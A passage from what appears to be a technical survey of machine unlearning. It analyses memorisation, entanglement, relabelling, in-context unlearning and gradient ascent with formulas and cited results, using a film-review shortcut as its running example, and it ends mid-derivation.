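The memorisation score measures this kind of gap for one example at a time. Triantafillou and colleagues pair it with cross-influence, the effect of training on example $i$ on the prediction for another example $j$:

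$$\mathrm{xinf}(i,j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j].$$

If a forget set has little influence on itself or on other examples, unlearning it should leave the model unchanged. If it strongly influences only itself, the model should get worse on the forget set and nowhere else. If it strongly influences both, correct removal will also make other predictions worse, so damage outside the forget set doesn't always mean the method is bad. For example, a company that deletes 850 favourable Oscar reviews should expect its model to do worse on new favourable ones.

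Scores for single examples can be misleading about the effect of deleting a group, though. In the counting model, deleting one favourable Oscar review lowers the prediction by 0.01 percentage points. Multiplying that by all 850 such reviews gives 8.5 points, but deleting them all lowers the prediction by 57 points, because each deletion has a larger effect as fewer reviews remain.

### How accurate should the model be on the forget set?

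How a retrained model performs on the forget set depends on how that set was chosen. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) gives three cases. A model retrained without a whole class should fail on that class. A model retrained without some randomly chosen clean examples should do about as well on them as the original model did. If the original model already misclassified the examples, the retrained model's behaviour on them is unpredictable.

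For random forget sets, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make the target precise. Let $\mathrm{Acc}_F$ be the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set and $\mathrm{Acc}_T$ its accuracy on test data. Then

$$\Pr\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_F| \ge e\big) \le 2\exp(-2|F|e^2).$$

The retrained model has never seen the forget set, so a randomly chosen forget set works like a fresh batch of test data. With 1,000 deleted examples and $e = 0.05$, the bound is about 1.3%, so a retrained model that gets 90% of test reviews right will almost certainly get between 85% and 95% of the deleted ones right. An unlearned model that gets only 50% of them right has moved away from the retrained model. This is a basic problem for methods such as gradient ascent that deliberately raise the error on the forget set.

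In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), an image classifier retrained without a random forget set misclassified 5.56% of that set and 5.83% of the test images. So if a retrained model predicts the forget set "about as well as before", that has to mean about as well as it predicts test data. Many networks classify every training example correctly, and the retrained model should not match that accuracy on the forget set.

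The lemma is useful because test accuracy is easy to measure without retraining anything. But its bound is uninformative for small forget sets. With 100 examples and $e = 0.05$ the bound is above 1, and lowering it to 5% requires allowing a gap of almost 14 points. The lemma also doesn't cover the reviews of a single user, who has particular tastes and a writing style.

A retrained model may correctly classify every example in a deliberately selected forget set. *Challenging Forgets* also searched for the images that are hardest to unlearn, and the model retrained without them misclassified none. Apparently, an example can be very hard to unlearn even when its predicted label doesn't need to change.

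### Memorised examples

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the target varies with memorisation. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and made three forget sets: the 3,000 images with the lowest memorisation scores, the 3,000 with scores nearest to 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. They graded each unlearned model with a "tug-of-war" score,

$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta_F)(1-\Delta_R)(1-\Delta_T),$$

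where the three $\Delta$s are the gaps in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget, retain and test sets. A perfect match scores 1.

| Memorisation of the forget set | Retrained model's accuracy on it | ToW: no change | ToW: more training on the retain set | ToW: random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.7% | 0.988 | 0.933 | 0.709 |
| Medium | 73.6% | 0.723 | 0.884 | 0.548 |
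| High | 23.4% | 0.231 | 0.760 | 0.877 |

On CIFAR-100, the retrained models' accuracy on the three sets was 99.9%, 52.6% and 2.6%. So the target accuracy for unlearning 3,000 images can be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the set.

For most methods, unlearning got harder as memorisation rose, because the original model was further from the retrained one. On CIFAR-10, relabelling worked best on the most memorised images, where the retrained model's accuracy was also very low.

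As with the Spielberg reviews, the model has probably memorised few of the favourable Oscar reviews and more of the hostile ones. Kwon and colleagues found a related pattern when they removed whole classes. Their models forgot bias-conflicting images easily but bias-aligned ones only with difficulty. Part of that difficulty might be harmless when the aim is to unlearn individual examples, because the retrained model would still get the bias-aligned ones right.

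Zhao and colleagues used their results to build a combined procedure and tested it on a forget set with 1,000 images from each of three levels of memorisation. On CIFAR-10 they did nothing about the least memorised images, trained further on the retain set for the middle group, and relabelled the most memorised with SalUn, a method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. The combined procedure scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for further training and 0.731 for SalUn when each was applied to all 3,000 images at once. On CIFAR-100, however, a form of descent-ascent was best for all three groups.

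*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) points out that memorisation scores take a lot of compute to calculate. Zhao and colleagues offer a substitute that takes little compute, the model's average confidence in the correct label over the course of training. Its rank correlation with the memorisation score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100.

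Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, seem to contradict all this. They analyse descent-ascent and prove, for a small network trained on a mixture of signal and noise, that examples are easier to forget when the network had to fit more noise, which means more memorisation. Let $w_k$ be the distance from the original solution after $k$ steps, $\eta$ the step size, $\alpha$ the weight on forgetting, and $H_R$ and $H_F$ the curvature of the error on the retain and forget sets. The average step is

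$$w_{k+1} = \big[I - \eta(1-\alpha)H_R + \eta\alpha H_F\big]\,w_k.$$

If the two sets have the same curvature $H$, the bracket becomes $I - \eta(1-2\alpha)H$. For any $\alpha$ below one half and a small enough step, the average update moves the model back toward where it started. Examples that share a strong signal with the retain set are therefore hard to remove, while noise peculiar to one example is not.

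The two results are compatible because they use different criteria for successful unlearning. Chang and Khanna check whether the model has moved away from its original solution, while Zhao and colleagues check whether it matches the retrained model. The retrained model relies on a cue such as "Oscar" about as much as the original did, so the unlearned model should mostly stay close to the original, and the resistance that Chang and Khanna describe does little harm.

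### Examples close to the retain set

Zhao and colleagues also studied entanglement, meaning how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix in the model's internal representations. If $\phi_i$ is the representation of example $i$, $R$ the retain set, and $\mu_R$, $\mu_F$ and $\mu$ the average representations of the retain set, the forget set and all the data, their score is

$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\lVert\phi_i - \mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F}\lVert\phi_j - \mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\big(\lVert\mu_R - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_F - \mu\rVert^2\big)}.$$

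The score is high when the forget and retain sets are each spread out and their centres lie close together. On CIFAR-10, the evidence that closeness to the retain set makes unlearning harder comes from forget sets with scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

Memorisation explains part of that difficulty. The average memorisation score rose from 0.08 in the least entangled set to 0.13 in the second and 0.39 in the most entangled. The retrained model got only 77% of the most entangled images right, compared with 95% of the least entangled. Comparing the first two sets is more informative because their memorisation scores barely differ. Between them, the score for the unchanged model fell only from 0.944 to 0.928, while random relabelling fell from 0.767 to 0.663 and SalUn from 0.783 to 0.656. Entanglement itself seems to hurt relabelling, but the evidence is weaker for the other methods.

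The forget sets chosen by memorisation were much more entangled still, with scores between about 14,700 and 32,800. Yet leaving the model unchanged scored 0.988 on the least memorised of them. Examples can therefore be thoroughly mixed with the retained data and still need almost no unlearning, as one would expect of reviews that share a cue.

These comparisons all changed the data, whereas Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data fixed and changed the model. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia and let biology articles update only a small reserved set of weights for a share of the training, which ranged from none to all of it across the models. This restriction separated biology from other topics in the models' representations. They used three methods to unlearn biology. At the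 same rise in error on biology, the least separated model lost about four times as much performance on the retained topics as the most separated models under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third, where the results overlapped.

The researchers acknowledge that the special training may have changed other things about the models, but this is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. The training would be hard to turn into a remedy for the film reviews because nobody knows in advance which reviewers will ask for deletion, whereas biology articles carry a topic label from the start.

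Shared structure can even make facts easier to lose, depending on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly facts in a language model connect to one another. Before unlearning, the model recalled well-connected facts more often, with average correlations between connectedness and recall of 0.39 to 0.51. After an ascent-based method, the correlation was negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive. This is probably because ascent repeatedly changes the weights that many forgotten facts share. After a different method, the correlation weakened but stayed positive.

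### Removing the examples or removing the cue

So far the target has been a model retrained without the forget set, which is what Triantafillou and colleagues mean by "untraining". They want to reserve "unlearning" for a more ambitious goal. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the training examples that show some behaviour, of which the forget set may be only a sample. The two targets are then

$$\text{untraining: } A(D \setminus F), \qquad \text{unlearning: } A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}).$$

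Untraining and unlearning coincide when the forget set contains every example of the behaviour. Otherwise they can differ greatly. If the forget set holds a few reviews that the model never memorised, untraining may require no change, while unlearning what those reviews have in common could require a large one. Similarly, a model trained with a strong differential privacy guarantee hardly depends on any single review, so untraining one takes no work, even though the model may have learned the Oscar shortcut from all the reviews together.

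In these terms, privacy requests and known bad labels call for untraining, while dangerous knowledge and partly discovered attacks call for unlearning. Researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning", but Triantafillou and colleagues argue that nobody has formalised these names and that it is unclear whether they describe what a method receives or what it achieves.

For a shortcut, however, the result of applying Triantafillou and colleagues' definition depends on which examples count as $S^{\text{full}}$. Suppose the company wants its model to unlearn the link between the Oscars and praise. If $S^{\text{full}}$ is all 1,000 Oscar reviews, the word never appears in the retraining data. If it is the 900 favourable reviews, the 100 that remain are all negative, and the word becomes a strong sign of a bad film. Deleting 800 favourable reviews would leave an even split,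 but the choice of which 800 is arbitrary. They concede that a partial forget set does not fully specify the behaviour, and that their definition suits only behaviours with a well-defined set of training examples.

Developers can have good reasons to want the cue gone. The retrained model will still misjudge hostile Oscar reviews, and will do so more often if the deleted reviews were mostly hostile. In a toxicity classifier, a similar cue could lead to the removal of harmless comments that mention a religion. If the favourable reviews came from a paid campaign and the company found only 100 of them, deleting those 100 would leave most of the campaign's effect in place.

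But a user's deletion request doesn't justify removing the cue. The other 900 Oscar reviews are still in the training data, and the link they contain improves accuracy on ordinary reviews. Removing the cue would also make the model differ from the retrained model for reasons unrelated to the deleted reviews, so it would be harder to check whether their influence was gone. A company that wants to both unlearn the reviews and reduce the shortcut should first match the retrained model, then reduce the shortcut separately and test the result on bias-conflicting reviews.

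## Removing examples by changing their labels

Relabelling needs no special preparation and little computation, since it only trains the existing classifier a little further. But the model also learns from the new labels, and when the forget set shares a shortcut with the rest of the data, this can change its predictions on reviews that nobody asked to delete.

### Choosing the new labels

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh proposed removing examples by changing their labels in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020). To forget a whole class, they give each of its examples a random wrong label and continue training for some iterations. To forget selected examples, they replace each one in the training data with a few copies that have random wrong labels. The examples being forgotten have to be kept until the extra training ends. This might matter legally, although Graves and colleagues note that the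 right to be forgotten allows up to a month.

*Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) writes a common form of the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in \tilde F}\ell(\tilde y \mid x;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R}\ell(y \mid x;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is the error on one example, $\tilde F$ is the forget set with its new labels $\tilde y$, and $R$ is the retain set. The first term trains the model to predict the new labels, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves what it learned from the retained data.

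The variants differ mainly in how they choose $\tilde y$. A single random draw gives each review a fixed new label, which a large network can memorise. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) tested a version that draws new labels from all the classes in every epoch (pass through the data). The model then has no fixed label to memorise, so its average loss on the forget set is lowest when it gives every class the same probability. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) contrasts random labels, which aim to make the model guess, with gradient ascent, which encourages wrong answers. SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, also trains on random labels.

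*Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning* (2023) instead adds one copy of the deleted example for each wrong label, so that the copies together offset the original.

Other methods pick a wrong label that is close to the right one. Kwon and colleagues describe versions that move each example to its nearest wrong class or to an extra "shadow" class. *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting* (2025) argues that a similar label disturbs the model less than an unrelated one, which pulls the weights in a very different direction from the original label and makes the model forget things it should keep.

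Changing labels is a sensible way to remove whole classes. A model retrained without the class "frog" must still assign some label to photographs of frogs, probably that of a similar animal. Boundary unlearning, which *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) includes among its baselines, tries to imitate these predictions. If only a single review is deleted, however, the retrained model will usually still predict its original label, so there is often no reason to change it.

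### When there are only two labels

With two labels, the relabelling variants reduce to two. A label drawn at random from both classes is the original one half the time, so about half the forget set gets another round of ordinary training. A random wrong label and the nearest wrong label are both always the opposite label. Flipping the label trains the classifier to label a favourable review as hostile, which the retrained model would almost never do.

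To see how relabeling affects a shortcut, suppose again that the classifier sees only whether a review contains the word "Oscar". Of the 1,000 reviews that do, 900 are positive. The company changes the labels of the reviews it wants to remove, gives every review equal weight and trains until the prediction stops changing.

| Reviews to remove | Retrained prediction | With random labels | With flipped labels |
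|---|---|---|---|
| 90 positive, 10 negative | 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 80 negative | 97.8% | 94% | 98% |
| 850 positive | 33% | 47.5% | 5% |

In the first row, 810 positive reviews remain outside the forget set. Random labels add about 50 more and flipping adds 10, so out of 1,000 reviews, the classifier learns from about 860 positive ones with random labels and 820 with flipping. Retraining leaves the shortcut as strong as before, while both kinds of relabelling weaken it. In the second row, flipping comes very close to the result of retraining, but only because changing 80 negative reviews to positive happens to have nearly the same effect as deleting them.

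More generally, let $p'$ be the retrained prediction, $n_R$ and $n_F$ the numbers of Oscar reviews in the retain and forget sets, and $q$ the share of the forget set that has a positive label after relabelling. The prediction becomes

$$p = \frac{n_R\,p' + n_F\,q}{n_R + n_F},$$

which equals $p'$ only if $q = p'$. The right labels are therefore the ones that the retrained model would predict. In the first row the original labels already have the right mix, and changing them can only do harm.

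*MUSO* (2024) makes a similar point about over-parameterised models, which have more than enough weights to fit their training data. It shows that adjusting the labels of the forget set can be enough to reach the retrained model, and argues that the labels should be based on the data rather than chosen at random. But a method with access to only the model and the forget set still can't determine the right labels.

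The weighting can matter more than the labels. The objective above averages each set separately, so with $\lambda = 1$ the 100 relabelled reviews count as much as the other 9,900 together. With this weighting, random labels lower the prediction in the first row to 53%, and flipped labels lower it to 17%. All reviews have equal weight when $\lambda = 99$.

Real classifiers use the whole review, and companies would normally stop the extra training early. A network might learn the new labels from the particular wording of the 100 reviews and barely change how much it relies on the shortcut, so the table shows a tendency but can't predict how a particular network will behave.

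Good settings can also compensate for a poor choice of new labels. Cadet and colleagues removed a random 10% of the images in five datasets and compared 18 unlearning methods on nine combinations of dataset and network. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18 network, random relabelling brought accuracy on the forget set to 55%, the same as the retrained model's. Test accuracy was 52%, compared with 55% for the retrained model. Over the nine combinations, relabelling was in the group closest to the retrained models five times and in the middle group four times.

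However, Cadet and colleagues tried 300 settings for each method and scored them partly by how close the resulting model's accuracy was to the retrained model's. A company that wants to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare against, and test accuracy is a reasonable substitute only when the reviews to be removed are chosen at random.

Relabelling has a clearer role when the original labels are wrong. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) still uses random labels as a baseline for correcting such errors. When there are only two labels, flipping one that is known to be wrong makes it correct. The review then becomes useful training data, but the company has corrected it rather than removed it.

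### How far the effect of random labels spreads

Whether relabelling 100 reviews weakens a shortcut depends on how much the new labels change the model's answers on other inputs. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) studied this effect in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*. They report using 21 tasks, such as answering science questions and recognising toxic statements, and turned each question into a choice between the right answer and one wrong one. They first trained the model on a task with correct answers, then trained it on the same questions with one of the two answers chosen at random as the label in each epoch, and tested it on new questions.

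They measured the result in two ways:

$$\text{forget gap} = \text{accuracy after forgetting} - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

$$\text{forget ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \tfrac{1}{2}}.$$

"Before" refers to the point after the model has been trained on correct answers. A model that ends at 55% accuracy has a forget gap of 5 points whatever its starting accuracy. The forget ratio does depend on the starting accuracy. It is 0.89 for a model that began at 95% and has lost nearly all of its skill, but 0.17 for one that began at 56% and has lost very little.

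The model learned to give nearly random answers to the questions it had trained on. Its answers to new questions changed a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The table shows accuracy on new questions after random-label training on 100 or up to 1,000 examples.

| Task | After 100 examples | After up to 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 77% | 50% |
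| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 57% | 50% |
| The same kind of task with more varied texts (MultiNLI) | 61% | 79% |
| Recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen) | 80% | 77% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 84% | 86% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of examples is not the main reason forgetting spreads on some tasks and not on others. Averaged over the 19 tasks they name, accuracy was 69% after 100 examples and 65% after the larger number. Accuracy on a single task could still change a great deal, as it did on BoolQ. They stopped training once test accuracy fell below 50%, so the entries at 50% do not show what accuracy the model would have reached with further training.

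The same tasks resisted forgetting when the labels were flipped. The forget ratio had a different denominator in that test, because a model that learns to give the opposite answer can score well below 50%. The pattern was also broadly the same in GPT-J-6B and in GPT-2, which is about 98% smaller than Llama 2.

The goal was to remove a skill, so 50% accuracy on new questions counted as success. For a company deleting individual reviews, the same result would be a serious failure. The results on science questions, which counted as failures, are closer to what the company wants, because the extra training changed the answers to the chosen examples but not to similar ones. Even then, near-random accuracy on the forget set would usually be too low.

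Training on random labels also harmed unrelated tasks. After training on science questions with random answers, the model still answered other science questions correctly but could only guess whether one sentence follows from another. On many tasks, the model forgot more after training on another task's random labels than on the task's own. How much it forgot depended mostly on which task was tested, and much less on which task it was trained on. A company that trains a general language model on relabeled reviews should therefore also test it on tasks other than sentiment.

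It is hard to predict where the damage will appear. Harder tasks were not consistently harder to forget. Forgetting spread somewhat more when the model had been less confident and when its internal representations of the questions varied less. Neither measure predicted which individual examples within a task the model would forget.

The order in which the model learned examples was a slightly better predictor of when it would forget each one. Zhang and colleagues counted an example as learned once the model gave the right answer at least 60% probability, and as forgotten once the probability fell to 60% or less. The examples the model learned first tended to be the last it forgot. The correlation was modest but consistent across tasks.

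This could matter for shortcuts, since networks often learn bias-aligned examples first. If the same tendency holds for sentiment, relabelling would change the hostile Oscar reviews sooner than the favourable ones. Kwon and colleagues found that bias-aligned images are harder to forget, which is consistent with this. But the link is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure shortcuts and none of the tasks they name is a standard sentiment dataset.

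Linear probes trained on the model's internal representations distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well after the random-label training as before. The training had changed the model's answers without removing the information behind them. This is weaker evidence of failure when the goal is to delete individual examples, since a model retrained without those examples might give the same probe result.

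Later studies examined whether such changes last. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) included random labels among six methods it applied to the language models Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It then trained the models again on the forget set to see whether the lost abilities returned, and argues that ordinary accuracy scores can be misleading. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that such a test can put back information that the unlearning had removed. For shortcuts in vision models, *Association Restoration Test* (2026) raises the concern that correct outputs alone do not show whether the model still holds a link between cue and label that could be restored.

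### Changing the labels in the prompt

A company can also relabel examples without training the model. In *In-Context Unlearning*, Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024) put the deleted examples into a language model's prompt. The prompt begins with the deleted texts, each with its label changed, followed by two, four or six other training examples with correct labels, and then the text to classify. The correctly labeled examples are meant to keep the changed labels from affecting the model's predictions too much.

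The experiments used language models fine-tuned on 25,000 examples from each of several datasets. Two were sentiment datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and Amazon product reviews. A third, AG News, contains news articles labeled with one of four topics. The experiments removed 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples at a time.

The removal test compared unlearned models' error on the deleted examples with the error of models that had never trained on them. An attacker used these errors to try to tell the two kinds of model apart. The test measured how often the attacker correctly identified an unlearned model while misidentifying only 1% of the never-trained models as unlearned. If unlearning works perfectly, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time.

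The prompt method did better than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons on Bloom 1.1B, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. With 5 or 10 deletions, gradient ascent did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Gradient ascent kept higher test accuracy than the prompt method when few examples were deleted, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 20 deletions, while the prompt method's stayed about the same. The prompt method also worked on SST-2 with Llama 2.

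As a control, Pawelczyk and colleagues replaced the deleted example with a random training example and flipped that label instead, and the attacker did better at low rates of false accusation. Keeping the deleted example in the prompt with its correct label also worked less well. So the effect came from changing the label of that particular example, not just from adding examples to the prompt. With only two correctly labeled examples, however, the flipped label overcorrected, and the attacker did better than against the original model.

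On a question-answering dataset, SQuAD, removing 10 examples lowered the attacker's success from 2.47% to 1.40%, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

This method may not count as removal, because the weights stay the same and anyone who can use the model without the special prompt gets the original model back. The company also has to store the reviews it was asked to delete and send them to the model with every query. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to steal prompts, and that large deletion requests make the prompts too long. They suggest the method as a patch until the company can update or retrain the model.

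If unlearning only means matching the outputs of a retrained model, the prompt and the model together could count as the unlearned system. But the attack tests the system on the deleted texts, whose flipped labels are in the prompt, so it does not show how the system treats other reviews with the same shortcut. Twenty reviews containing "Oscar", with their labels flipped, might make the model associate the word with negative reviews while the prompt is in use.

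Changing the labels of examples in a prompt may be better described as overriding the old examples than as removing them, because language models can learn reversed labels from a prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gave several models examples with reversed labels, such as "non-hate" in place of "hate", and all the models learned the new labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

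### Whole classes of documents and ratings

Relabelling often damages text classifiers when the aim is to forget a whole class. In *Delete and Retain*, Goel and Sridhar (2025) removed classes one at a time from three document collections. They used a simple classifier based on weighted word counts and compared random relabelling with retraining and with their own new method. The table shows accuracy on the remaining classes.

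| Method | 20 Newsgroups | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.7% | 95.7% | 98.4% |
| Random relabelling | 83.5% | 84.6% | 88.5% |
| Goel and Sridhar's method | 93.2% | 95.0% | 97.6% |

The method first estimates how the deleted class influenced the weights and subtracts that influence. It then blocks the deleted label, so each document gets the label that the model ranks next. On documents from the deleted class, the resulting labels matched the retrained model's 88% to 90% of the time. On DBpedia, the method took about 53 seconds, while retraining took 602 seconds.

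Random labels do damage here because AG News has only four classes, so forgetting one means giving random labels to about a quarter of the articles and keeping them in the training data. But the comparison does not show that the next-best label is a better choice for relabelling, since Goel and Sridhar's method also changes the weights in a different way. It is even weaker evidence about shortcuts in sentiment data, where the next-best label is always the opposite opinion.

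Image classifiers can lose much more accuracy when the unlearning request is large. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), relabelling 100 randomly chosen classes reduced accuracy on the retained training images to 14.3%, compared with 76.0% after retraining. With SalUn, it was 22.1%.

Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques*, found a similar problem in sentiment data. They trained MARBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, on 40,000 hotel reviews rated one to five, and tried to remove each rating in turn. Relabelling made the model forget the rating completely, but caused "very high degradation" in its performance in all five cases. When they removed the class "rocket" from an image classifier with 100 classes, the same method kept about 98% of the original accuracy on the other classes. A rating probably covers a much larger share of the data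 than "rocket" did, and four-star and five-star reviews use much of the same language.

Safa and colleagues' experiments with randomly chosen images also show how easily relabelling can look better than it is. They removed 5% of the training images from a vision transformer, a type of image classifier. The retrained model kept practically all of the original model's accuracy on the deleted images, while the relabelled one kept 86%. On their membership test, the deleted images averaged 0.85 after retraining and 0.38 after relabelling. The retrained model is the standard for unlearning, so the low score after relabelling suggests that relabelling went too far. Safa and colleagues instead conclude that relabelling succeeded and retraining failed to unlearn.

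### Forgetting a keyword in film reviews

One sentiment experiment chose its forget set by a word, as in the Oscar example. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA*, trained DistilBERT on IMDb film reviews and then tried to make it forget the reviews that contain "comedy". They avoided random labels because these can introduce noise and disturb what the model has learned. Instead, they used the model's average prediction on the retained reviews as a soft label for every deleted one:

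$$\tilde y = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} f(x).$$

IMDb has about as many positive reviews as negative ones, so this label is close to "50% positive". The method also moves the model's internal representations of the deleted reviews towards the average for the retained ones. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small additional matrices.

| Method | Accuracy on "comedy" test reviews | Accuracy on other test reviews |
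|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| More training on the retain set | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.0% | 49.5% |
| Imitating an untrained model on the forget set | 56.5% | 93.1% |
| Qin and colleagues's method | 50.9% | 93.4% |

Qin and colleagues treat the last two results as successes. They generally judge unlearning by how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained model. They reject that standard here because they want the model to forget its sentiment bias towards texts with the keyword, and retraining on the other reviews does not achieve this. They do not report the retrained model's accuracy on the "comedy" reviews.

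Removing a bias about comedies is a legitimate goal, but an unbiased classifier would not have to guess. It would still understand whether a review calls a comedy wonderful or dreadful. The new model can no longer judge these reviews, whether or not it was biased. Accuracy of about 50% also does not rule out a strong bias, because a model that called every comedy review positive would get about half of them right.

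There may have been little bias to remove, since Zhou and colleagues found only a weak comedy shortcut in the same kind of model. Qin and colleagues did not vary the strength of the link between comedy and sentiment, report positive and negative reviews separately, or compare against plain random relabelling. Their experiment is good evidence that a method can make a sentiment classifier guess about one group of reviews without harming its performance on the rest, but it provides little evidence about how to delete those reviews or remove a shortcut.

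### Relabelling with a known shortcut

No published experiment appears to relabel individual sentiment examples while controlling the strength of a shortcut. Kwon and colleagues control the bias, but they work with images and whole classes. For text, the closest experiment is probably the one in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about groups of people. The researchers linked the labels to the groups, and SalUn, which uses random labels, harmed the model's performance on related sentences in the retain set.

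This fits the counting example, in which wrong labels on some reviews change the prediction for others with the same cue. But the experiment is about toxicity, and its stated aim is to reduce performance on the forget set as far as possible. It also has no comparison with a retrained model, so retraining might have caused some of the same harm to related sentences.

A simple experiment could test this directly. Researchers could add a neutral word to film reviews so that it went with a favourable label 50%, 75% or 95% of the time, then relabel the same number of reviews in each version and retrain a model for comparison. The most informative measurement would be accuracy on new reviews containing the word, reported separately for favourable and hostile reviews. If relabelling weakens the shortcut more than retraining does, the relabelled model should do worse than the retrained one on the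 favourable reviews and better on the hostile ones.

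## Removing examples by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent keeps each deleted review's original label and trains the model to predict that label less well. With only two labels, this changes the model in the same direction as flipping the label, but by a different amount. Suppose the model gives a favourable review a 99% chance of being positive. If the label is flipped, the update starts out proportional to 0.99 and shrinks as the model learns the new label. With gradient ascent, the update starts out proportional to 0.01 and grows as the predictions get worse, when it should be shrinking.

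### The update rules

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\eta$ for the step size, and $L_F$ and $L_R$ for the average error on the forget set and the retain set. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves the weights along the gradient of the forget-set error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_F(\theta).$$

Descent-ascent also trains on the retain set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_R(\theta) - \rho\,\nabla L_F(\theta)\big).$$

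The number $\rho$ sets how much the ascent counts. With $\rho = 0$, this is ordinary training on the retain set.

NegGrad+ is a common name for descent-ascent with both terms in a single loss function. SCRUB is a related but more elaborate method that works mainly with the original model's outputs instead of the labels. It trains the new model to stay close to the original's outputs on the retain set and, in the first few epochs, to move away from them on the forget set.

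For a linear model with a penalty on large weights, ordinary training on the retain set would eventually produce the same model as retraining from scratch, whatever the starting point, so gradient ascent would be unnecessary. But a neural network that already fits its training data has little error left to correct. *Attribute-to-Delete* points out that more training on the retain set then hardly changes the network's predictions on the forget set, which is why many methods use ascent to raise the forget-set error directly.

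### A stopping point for every example

Cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, equals $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It has no upper limit, so ascent can keep raising it indefinitely. Ascent should stop when the error reaches the level that the retrained model would have, but the company doesn't know that level. *Attribute-to-Delete* calls this the missing-targets problem.

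The target error also differs between examples. The error on the favourable Oscar review discussed earlier should rise from 0.01 to 0.11, since its probability should fall to 90%. The error on the memorised hostile review should rise from 0.05 to 1.90, since its probability should fall to 15%.

Even knowing the average target wouldn't be enough. With nine favourable reviews for every hostile one, the average is 0.28, and a model could reach it by assigning a probability of 75% to the correct label of every review. That probability is too low for the favourable reviews and much too high for the hostile ones.

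*Attribute-to-Delete* shows the same problem with SCRUB on images. The model's predictions came closest to those of the retrained models at different times for different images, and many then moved away as training continued. One remedy is datamodel matching, which first estimates the retrained models' prediction for each example and then trains towards that estimate.

The problem appears even in a linear model. *Attribute-to-Delete* fitted a linear model to 100 random examples with 400 features each, then used descent-ascent to remove five of the examples. The weights quickly moved towards those of the retrained model, but then went past them and diverged. About 24% of what the five examples contained lay in directions that the retained examples also covered, but less than 0.01% of the correct change in the weights lay there. The rest of the correct change was in directions unique to the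 deleted examples. Ascent does not separate the two kinds of direction, so it also changes the weights along the shared ones.

### What happens to a shared cue

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues worked out what descent-ascent does to such a common feature. They do not discuss shortcuts, but one of their models describes a shortcut well if each feature represents a cue.

The model is the linear classifier used earlier to derive the formula for a cue's weight. The cue always points to the correct label, with strength 1, and the examples that contain it share no features with the others. A ridge penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, discourages large weights. The error on an example with features $x$ and label $y$ (1 or −1) is the exponential loss $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, which replaces the usual logistic loss because it is easier to analyse.

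Descent-ascent minimises the average error on the retain set minus the average error on the forget set, plus the penalty. This corresponds to $\rho = 1$ in the update rule above.

Let $n$, $n_R$ and $n_F$ be the numbers of examples in the full data, the retain set and the forget set, and let $c$, $c_R$ and $c_F$ be the numbers of those that contain the cue. Setting the slope of each objective to zero gives the weight on the cue in the original model, the retrained model and the model after descent-ascent:

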